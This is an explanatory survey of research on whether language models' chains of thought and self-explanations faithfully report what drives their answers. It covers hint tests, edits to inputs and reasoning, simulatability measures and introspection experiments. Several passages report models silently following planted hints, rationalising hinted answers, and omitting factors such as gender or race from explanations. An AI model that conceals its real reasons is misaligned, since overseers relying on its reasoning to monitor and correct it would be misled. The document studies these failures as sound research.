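Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran the test on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer. The simple version of the hint was a block of data about the question, with a wrong option labelled as the answer. The researchers subtracted chance as follows:

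excess = share of questions where the model follows the hint without mentioning it − share where it picks that option with no hint

For the invented model above, the excess is 18/80 − 4/80, or 17.5 percentage points. The excess was positive for all 11 real models, ranging from 3 points for two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b, to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

The models that followed hints most often were not always the least likely to mention them. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but mentioned them at about the average rate. GPT-5.5 followed a moderate number and was the least likely to mention them. A mention rate reported alone can mislead. A model that follows 2% of hints and mentions none of those does less harm than one that follows 60% and mentions half.

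The results were more encouraging when following the hint required a calculation. In one hint, the answer was given as (X + D) mod 4, with A = 0, B = 1 and so on. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C. A model that can't do this calculation internally has to write it out, where a reader can see it. Most models followed such hints without mentioning them only about as often as would be expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed them often but almost always showed the calculation.

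This supports the argument Emmons and colleagues made in 2025, after testing Google's Gemini models, that a chain of thought is most informative when the model can't reach the answer without it. Dhoot and colleagues point out another possible reason for their result: a model may be less inclined to use a hint once it has written out how the hint works. They also found that models usually wrote out the calculation even when they could have managed without it. However, the models weren't prompted to hide anything, and training that penalized suspicious reasoning could change this habit.

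Scores also depend on what counts as a mention. In an experiment on an OLMo model, Dhoot and colleagues counted reasoning as a mention only if it relied on the planted answer. An early version of the model often did this openly. In one case, it worked out C, found B in the planted data, and wrote "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". Later versions followed fewer hints but more often built a new argument for the hinted option. In 76% of the final version's unmentioned cases, the reasoning referred to the planted data but didn't give it as the reason for the answer.

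*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) uses an even stricter standard. The model passes only if its reasoning includes an explicit decision to fit the answer to the user's preference. For example, a model gets a question about a county board's vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence that the user is liberal or conservative. Some prompts summarize the preference, while others include raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer it. The material appears either in the user's message or in the output of a tool.

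All 15 open models in the study stated the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. These results matter for AI agents, which often read emails and documents through tools. The exact rates are less certain than the comparisons, because a second judge model found more stated decisions for every model.

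Models can also be unfaithful without artificial hints like these. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a study by Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" In some cases, a model reasoned its way to "Yes" on both. At least one of the two arguments must be wrong, and an unmentioned factor may be pushing the model towards "Yes".

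### Changing the words of the input

A hint test checks for one influence that the researchers chose in advance. Other tests start from the model's explanation and check whether its implications hold. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models to classify a film review as positive or negative, then to list the words needed to tell which it was. They replaced those words with "[REDACTED]" and asked for a new classification, with "unknown" as a possible answer. If the model still classified the review as positive, the listed words were not as necessary as the explanation implied. They asked for the second classification in a new conversation, so the model couldn't adjust it to fit its earlier answer.

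The researchers also had models rewrite the input to reverse the judgment. For example, Llama 2 rejected a biology graduate for a senior software job. When asked for the smallest edit that would reverse the decision, it replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. The edit passed the test because Llama 2 accepted the edited application in a new conversation.

No model passed consistently. Llama 2's rewrites worked only for film reviews, while its word lists worked for two of the other three tasks but not for film reviews. Mistral was far better than the other models at listing the important words in film reviews.

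Passing the test shows that removing the words had the predicted effect. It doesn't show how the model used them, and a model could pass by identifying the words a person would need. Failing is less informative, because a different prompt might have produced a better list. Madsen and colleagues still count one failure as a serious problem, since ordinary users don't try several prompts before believing an explanation.

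Adding words to an input can expose influences that nobody thought to ask about. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained small models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to explain why. In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model correctly answered that the second may or may not be true, because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the second sentence, the model switched to "contradiction", which is right, since the suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention blue.

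Atanasova and colleagues searched for such insertions by trying several words at several positions in each input. On the three datasets, they found at least one unmentioned insertion that changed the worst-scoring model's answer for 37% to 59% of the inputs. These figures don't estimate how often the models' explanations are unfaithful, because the researchers were looking for failures and counted an input if they found even one. An inserted word can also change an answer indirectly, by making the model focus on a different part of the sentence. The researchers assume that this is rare but did not check.

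Random insertions often produce sentences that no one would write. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM* (2025) repeats the test with 20,000 insertions per dataset, after filtering for the most natural 5%. Models that were more accurate at the task also scored as more faithful. But an explanation passes if it contains the inserted word, so one that copied the whole input would always pass, regardless of what caused the answer.

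### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Researchers can also keep the question the same and change the chain of thought. If the answer stays the same however they change the reasoning, the model probably didn't use the reasoning to reach it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried this on a model with 175 billion weights, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence, asked for an answer, and compared it with the answer after the full text. Separately, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

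In one question, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. Its answer clearly depended on its written reasoning, because when the researchers changed 24% to 20% in that reasoning, it went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

On other tasks, the reasoning made very little difference to the answers. The first two columns of figures show roughly how many answers changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or added a mistake.

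| Task | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Choosing the end of a text | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model could answer almost all the easy science questions without reasoning, so its chain of thought could add little. But how much reasoning affected the answer did not closely match how much it improved accuracy. On the logic questions, reasoning often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only one point.

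Two more changes ruled out other explanations for the benefit of reasoning. Replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots gave no improvement, so the benefit did not come just from the extra computation of producing more tokens. GPT-4's results on ciphers were similar when it wrote asterisks instead of letters. Rewording the chain of thought made little difference, which suggests that the original wording did not contain useful hidden information.

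These tests can show that a model ignored its written reasoning, but they can't show that the reasoning was complete, because a chain of thought can determine the answer and still leave out a hint. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after researchers delete the line "144 = 12 × 12". The model may have used that line originally, then recalled the answer another way once the line was gone. The edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, and a model may treat a planted mistake as a typo.

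Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their reasoning for most tasks, whereas more accurate models did better on the insertion test. These results are compatible because a more capable model may need its written reasoning less and also be more likely to mention a word that mattered. Sun therefore argues that no single measure of explanations is enough for every task.

### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

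Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A few sentences can't report everything that affected an answer, but what they do report may be accurate. The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three kinds of hint: at least 80% of the explanations failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. In one of their further tests on these failures, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In those cases, the reasoning affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

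To measure how much it mattered, they split the hint's effect into two parts. The first is the effect of adding the hint to the question while keeping the reasoning that the model wrote without it:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | question with hint, original reasoning) − P(hinted answer | question, original reasoning)

The second is the effect of leaving the hint out of the question but using the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it:

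indirect effect = P(hinted answer | question, reasoning written with hint) − P(hinted answer | question, original reasoning)

If the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the original reasoning and 40% with the new reasoning, the indirect effect is 30 percentage points. When the hint came from a professor, the indirect effect was positive for every small model and task, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The hint had changed the reasoning, possibly a little at each step, and the reasoning had changed the answer, so these chains of thought didn't just justify an answer the model had already reached.

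The same is true of the invented school that screens applicants for a music teaching job. A home address could steer the model's reasoning towards the applicant's short experience, and that reasoning could produce the rejection. A head teacher who read it would still not learn that the address had played a part. Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors, and a hint that reverses an answer is clearly important. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to define faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test measures whether a model reports a known influence, which is what the head teacher needs.

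Their other argument is that models mention hints more often when they have more chances. They sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a group would mention the hint. With 16 responses and a hint from a professor, that chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that mentioned the hint at random in only 13% of its responses would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 (1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89), yet someone who read a single response would usually see no mention of it.

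Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would have increased in a similar way for every kind of hint. Instead, the small models almost never mentioned hints given as data blocks or as black squares marking an option, however many responses they gave. This suggests that the kind of hint matters, but it doesn't help someone reading a single response. Also, only 36% of the mentions reported by the automated judge were real, and more responses give it more chances to report a false one. When the researchers repeated the tests that changed the reasoning or the model, using cases where the hint's words didn't appear at all, the results held.

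### What the tests assume

Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out in 2020 that most faithfulness tests depend on at least one of three assumptions. In *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that all three fail for language models.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so one run isn't enough to establish how it reasons. Equally accurate models can also give very different explanations.

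According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers rely on this when they make a small edit and attribute any change in the answer to the edit's meaning. But a language model's answer can also change with spacing, capital letters or punctuation, even when only a comma is removed. An inserted word might change the answer simply because the text is different.

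The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. A model that relies on what it learned in training may barely use the input at all. Some models still label a text positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling.

Better experiments can answer much of the first two objections. Repeated runs show how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same, and meaningless edits, such as an extra space, show how much the answers change after any edit. If adding a professor's opinion moves 30% of answers to option C and adding a space moves 2%, sensitivity to small changes can't explain the difference. The third objection is harder to answer, but Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that it can count against the explanation as well as the test. If a model's explanation attributes its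 answer to certain words, but the model gives the same answer without them, the explanation was probably wrong.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) make a more basic objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argue that these tests measure only self-consistency, because they compare a model's outputs with each other without examining the process that produced them. An explanation can be consistent with the model's other outputs and still be false. For example, a model that always wrote that it had considered every hint would pass the hint test, even if a hint had affected the answer in a different way than the model described. Parcalabescu and Frank also doubt that such tests can support firm conclusions about a single explanation.

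This objection weakens the evidence from a passed test more than the evidence from a failed one. Claude's description of carrying the 1 was consistent with its answer of 95, and researchers had to intervene on its internal features to discover that it had added the numbers differently. But a failed test can refute an explanation without anyone examining the model's internals, as the edits to the music teacher's application showed.

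### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

A model's final answer is often correct even when its chain of thought contains an error. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in the next step without comment. The written steps would have led to a different answer from the model's.

Such cases are hard to count in ordinary text because someone has to judge each step. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues used artificial arithmetic problems in which a program could check whether each step used the right quantities. One problem is to work out how many organs a salt marsh has, given facts about its manatees. The number of manatees in the marsh and the number of salivary glands in each manatee are both 21, so a solution that added the wrong one would reach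 the right answer by an invalid step.

The researchers trained small models, with 124 million weights, only on correct solutions of up to 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. On problems with 23 operations, the hardest in the study, the main model got 2,376 of 4,096 answers right, but its reasoning for 750 of those (31.6%) was invalid. In just over half of the 750, the arithmetic was correct and the text was well formed, so a reader could find the error only by comparing the solution with the problem.

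The researchers also trained a model on solutions with the first 10% of sentences scrambled. It was as accurate as one trained on the unscrambled solutions, even on the hardest problems, although none of its solutions passed the check. Models trained on solutions to unrelated problems got 82% of the familiar problems right, compared with 88% for a model that wrote no solution, so writing the solutions probably didn't help them. The partly scrambled text did help on harder problems.

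Puduppully and colleagues show that a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning printed above it is valid, especially on problems harder than those in training. They did not test faithfulness, since an invalid solution could accurately record invalid reasoning. Their models are also tiny by current standards.

Another problem is that larger models may write down less of what they do. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues found in November that this ability closely tracks improvements in pre-training. As it grows, fewer hints will be complex enough to force a model to write out its reasoning. How complex a hint must be already differs between models. Dhoot and colleagues found that when a hint required multiplying large numbers, written reasoning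 raised GPT-5.5's accuracy at working it out by 44 to 56 percentage points. The gain for Claude Opus 4.8 was at most 12 points, so it could usually work out the same hint without writing anything.

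## Predicting a model's next decision from its explanation

Hint tests can detect when a model's explanation leaves something out, but they don't measure how much a reader can learn from what it includes, and they only work on models that hints can sway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that newer models increasingly resist hints and propose a test that doesn't depend on them. If an explanation describes how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict the model's next decision.

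Suppose a model judges that a man in his forties with chest pain does not have heart disease, and explains that he is fairly young and has normal blood pressure. An observer then reads about a second patient, identical except that he is over 60, and guesses the model's verdict, once without the explanation and once with it. A guess is correct if it matches the model's verdict, even if that verdict is wrong. Researchers use this test to measure simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's answers on related inputs.

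### Measuring the gain

One pair of patients shows very little, so Mayne and colleagues compare the observer's accuracy over many pairs. Their measure is the normalized simulatability gain:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of an observer's errors that explanations remove. If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, errors fall from 30 to 21 per 100 predictions, so the gain is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.30. Dividing by the original errors lets us compare easy and hard tasks, since an observer who is already right 95% of the time can improve by only five percentage points. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

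Mayne and colleagues used seven public datasets. Six contain records about people, from which the model had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned over $50,000, or whether a bank customer would open a savings product. The seventh consists of dilemmas for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of cases. The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five language models, four of them among the 18, acted as the observer, and the researchers averaged their results.

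The second case should be realistic and similar to the first. In the six sets of records, the second case was another real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Changing features automatically can produce impossible people, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. A second case that is too different tests something other than the explanation. If a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one, an observer still can't predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that also depends on what weight the model would give for the bill.

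### What the explanations added

Explanations from all 18 models improved the observers' predictions. The normalized gain ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, which has only 4 billion weights. The last column shows how often all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five observers wrong |
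|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models explained themselves badly, but beyond a modest size, bigger models were not reliably better. Letting a model reason longer also made little difference. For the Qwen models, the short explanation addressed to the user helped more than the full chain of thought, perhaps because the chain was over five times as long and did not single out the features that mattered.

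Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that gives different verdicts on the same patient can't be predicted perfectly. To find out how many, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated how well an observer would do by always predicting the most likely verdict. For Qwen3-32B, this observer would have reached a gain of 78%, compared with 36% for observers who used the model's explanations. Most of the shortfall from 100% therefore came from the explanations or from how the observers used them.

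The observers also tended to predict a changed verdict when the patient changed, which inflated the benefit of explanations. When the verdict stayed the same, one observer, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% with one. Better observers made this mistake less often and had less to gain. Explanations raised accuracy by 11 or 12 points for the three weakest observers but by only about 5 points for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Even after normalizing, the gain was about 23% or 24% for those two and 34% for the weakest.

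### A principle that failed when the victims changed

In one of the driving dilemmas, a car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people, and that the number of deaths was the same either way. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men. By its stated principle, GPT-5.2 should still have chosen to continue, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

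Both models spared the women both times, although neither explanation mentioned gender as a reason. This suggests that gender decided their choices, but each model answered each version only once, so the switch could also be chance. Either way, the explanation was a poor guide to the next case, where the model dropped what it had presented as a firm principle.

A less dramatic example comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned over $50,000, and its explanation was that her occupation was the deciding factor. When the woman was Black and divorced but had the same job, it predicted that she earned less. The explanation did not mention race or marital status. Because both changed at once, the two cases don't show whether race, marital status, or both affected the prediction.

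Models seem to have had trouble explaining how they used complicated evidence, whether or not it was sensitive. The wider results don't fit well with the idea that models were hiding their prejudices, although these cases look that way. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the second person differed in education, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. In the breast cancer data, they were most common when radiation therapy differed.

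The figures for misleading explanations, about 5% to 15%, include every explanation after which all five observers were wrong, even if they would have been wrong without it.

### An earlier test that found no benefit

Three years earlier, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) ran a similar test and found that explanations didn't help observers predict a model's answers. It used yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring and self-preservation. It avoided questions with a correct answer because an observer who knows calculus, for example, can predict a good model's answer to a calculus question without needing the explanation.

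GPT-4 was the observer. For each new question, it saw ten similar questions with the model's answers and, in some conditions, an explanation of each answer. It then estimated how likely the model was to say yes. The researchers scored these estimates by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far they were from the model's actual probabilities, with zero for a perfect match. The average was 0.10 for one model with or without self-explanations, while for the other, self-explanations worsened it from 0.08 to 0.10. Three other kinds of explanation, including two that highlighted influential words, didn't consistently improve the predictions either. GPT-4's predictions did improve when the researchers supplied explanations they knew to be true, so it was capable of using a good explanation.

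The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Mills and colleagues tested 2023 models with 3 and 7 billion weights, and Mayne and colleagues got their worst results from very small models. Many of the earlier study's questions were about ethics, and in the later study the driving dilemmas had the lowest gain of the seven datasets, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. GPT-4, the observer in the earlier study, also saw ten of the model's answers even without explanations, whereas the later study's observers saw one. An explanation adds less when the observer already knows more about the model. The positive result is best read as applying to competent models, in fairly simple classification tasks, for observers who have seen little of the model's behaviour.

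### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation might help an observer predict a model's next decision simply by being sensible. For example, reading that high blood pressure is a risk factor reminds the observer of something that most models take into account, no matter who wrote the explanation.

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that gave the same verdict on the same case. They kept the three best models in each family and left out observers from the same families. The table shows the normalized gain.

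| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped observers predict its next decision more than another model's explanations did, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had only just joined, while Sonnet stressed her low pay in a junior post despite a degree. Both models then judged a second employee, who had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's second verdict correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the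 other model's.

Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that an outsider can't get from the models' answers. Part of the advantage could come from a model having its own chain of thought available when it writes the explanation. But the Gemma models, which don't write a chain of thought, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

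In the same table, explanations borrowed from other models achieved about nine tenths of the gain, even though those models were explaining their own verdicts and had no information about the model the observer was predicting. Most of what an observer learned was therefore about how capable models in general tend to judge such cases.

The remaining advantage is real, but it doesn't require a model to look inside itself, because the same weights produce both the verdict and the explanation. If training has made GPT-5.2 give a lot of weight to how long people have been in a job, it may do so both when it decides and when it explains the decision, without drawing on any record of how it decided. The comparison also gave the outsiders very little information about the model, since they matched it on only a single verdict. An outsider who had read hundreds of its verdicts might have noticed its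 habits and explained them just as well.

### Whether models can look inward

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, had already made a comparison in which the outsider could study the model. They asked models about their own hypothetical answers, such as what the second letter of their reply would be if they were asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u", and it had to do so without writing the continuation first.

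In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on thousands of examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of task, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%.

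In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude, without describing the change to it. On questions where its behaviour had shifted, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

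But the ability was narrow. Before the special training, the models did little better than someone who always guessed the most common answer. Even afterwards, they couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and they didn't consistently improve on other tests of self-knowledge.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model would internally work out that its answer would be "Fuji" and then give the second letter. A commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a forum post about the study, argues that the model has merely learned to treat the question as "What is the second letter of the answer to this?" On either description, the model uses its own way of answering, which an outsider lacks, but this reveals only what it would say. A model could use the same method to predict its verdict on a second patient without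 any information about why it reached the first.

Researchers disagree about which controls a claim of introspection needs. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) would require a model to report on itself more accurately than another model with the same information can. If a model guesses from its own sentence how much randomness the software used to generate it, and another model can guess equally well from that sentence, the first model need not have introspected. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds a control for how similar the two models are, since similar models should predict each other well. With that control, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models, according to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In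 the tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines, a simple linear calculation on the input text did as well as the model's own reports, so the model could have based those reports on the input text.

### Putting a thought into a model

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Claude's access to its internal states more directly, by changing them. He recorded Claude's internal activity when someone asked about a word such as "dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference served as a pattern for the concept of dust. He then told Claude that he might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

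Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the injection strength and location that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own mention of the concept. The injections didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated yes-or-no questions, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain the results.

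The model failed in most trials. In one, after Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, it denied noticing anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With stronger injections the model often lost track of the question. Even the successful replies contained details, such as how the thought felt, that Lindsey couldn't verify and thinks the model may have made up.

In another experiment, which is closer to explaining an output, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that point, it tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text, which counts against the view that a model has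 no access to that state when it explains itself. The answer was still wrong, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the concept.

These results come from an artificial situation and from models that Anthropic has since replaced. They show that some self-reports depend on internal states, but not that a model can report which of a patient's features led to its diagnosis. To do that, the model would have to identify a cause as well as notice a concept. Lindsey describes the models' introspective ability as highly unreliable.

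### Asking models about themselves in general

More recent evidence gives less support to the idea that models know their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine public tests, covering matters such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each subject when the user objected. The researchers measured the correlation between the model's predictions and its actual rates, where 1 means the patterns match perfectly and 0 means they don't match at all.

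| What the observer used | Correlation with real behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |

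Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The leading models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no detectable advantage in self-knowledge. When the researchers gave a model's past results to both that model and an outside model, the outside model made better predictions. Models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

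Blandfort and Pawar asked for general forecasts, not for explanations of a decision the model had just made, so their results don't contradict the gains in the patient test. In that test, the model's explanation of its verdict on one patient made a specific claim, and the next patient was nearly the same. But both studies suggest that most of the useful information in a model's statements about itself is about models in general.

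### Right predictions from wrong explanations

An explanation can also lead to a correct prediction while being wrong about the cause. For example, Claude claims to carry the 1 when it adds 36 and 59. A reader who believed this would correctly predict that Claude answers 95, even though Claude doesn't compute the sum that way.

Suppose a model judging employees from the staff records uses only seniority but cites salary in its explanation. Junior employees usually earn less, so the second employee may be both more senior and better paid. An observer who relies on the explanation will then predict the right verdict for the wrong reason. Only a pair who differ in just one of these features would expose the mistake. Real records probably contain fewer such pairs than invented ones would, so using realistic people makes it somewhat harder to separate the effects of seniority and salary.

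Mills and colleagues describe simulatability as necessary for an explanation to be both faithful and complete, so this test, like a hint test, is better at refuting an explanation than at confirming one.

Using language models as observers creates further problems. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had observers predict how another model would classify texts, such as which profession it would assign to a short biography. Observers given only the names of the categories scored above 70% on several datasets, and explanations changed few of their predictions. They were apparently classifying the texts themselves. Subtracting the accuracy without explanations, as Mayne and colleagues do, stops that accuracy from being credited to the explanations, but the result will still understate the value of explanations if the observer largely ignores them.

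When Poché and colleagues replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 1", the best-scoring explanation only showed which name belonged to which label, and contained no information about how the model classified anything.

Conversely, information about a model's internals may not help anyone predict its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* describes an automated search for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI observer was given a conversation and a proposed edit like this one, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read the model's internal activity didn't improve the observer's predictions. The tools usually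 detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them, which an explanation should provide.

### From the average to a single case

The average is of limited help to a doctor deciding whether to rely on one explanation. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the observers were still wrong in about 18 of 100 cases, and the average doesn't show which ones. The gain is also a net figure, so some explanations may have turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

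Explanations that improve observers' predictions on average can make them worse in a particular use. Gemma 3 12B's explanations produced a gain of 34% over all seven datasets, but the gain was −30% on the driving dilemmas, where observers would have done better to ignore them. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

The models also stated how confident they were, and for the commercial models, explanations given with high confidence were more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's high-confidence explanations raised observers' accuracy by 17 points, compared with 9 points for its medium-confidence ones. But stated confidence did not indicate whether the verdict was correct. Across all the models, high-confidence verdicts were right 57% of the time and medium-confidence ones 58%.

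A better check is to edit the case and ask the model again several times, as with the music teacher's application. People most need the explanation to be right when this check isn't possible, for instance when the decision came at the end of a long task that nobody can repeat.

### Training models to explain themselves

Developers might also train models to give better explanations. The difficulty is that nobody has a supply of true explanations to train on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, got around this by measuring which word in a text mattered most:

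influence of a word = P(model's answer | full text) − P(model's answer | text with the word blanked out)

For "I hate waking up early", which the model classified as negative, the word that explains the answer might be "hate". The researchers used such words to write 50,000 short explanations in each of three styles: naming the word, blanking it out, or replacing it so that the answer would change, as in "I love waking up early". They then trained two models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, on these explanations. They scored the models by applying Madsen and colleagues' editing test to new texts and counting how often each model's answer changed.

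| Style of explanation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most important word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Change a word to reverse the answer | 30.3% | 59.5% |

These figures are for the larger model on short social media posts. Training it on correct classifications instead did not produce the same improvement, so the benefit came from the explanations. Training on one style of explanation often helped with the others, but training on one task reliably helped the model explain new tasks only when it had to name words. In a few settings, training made the explanations worse.

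Even after training, most of the explanations that named a word failed the test, partly because in many texts no single word determines the model's decision. Even the explanations that Doi and colleagues constructed for the larger model passed only 30% to 44% of the time. The researchers also left open whether the trained explanations help people predict the model's decisions, which is the question in the patient test.

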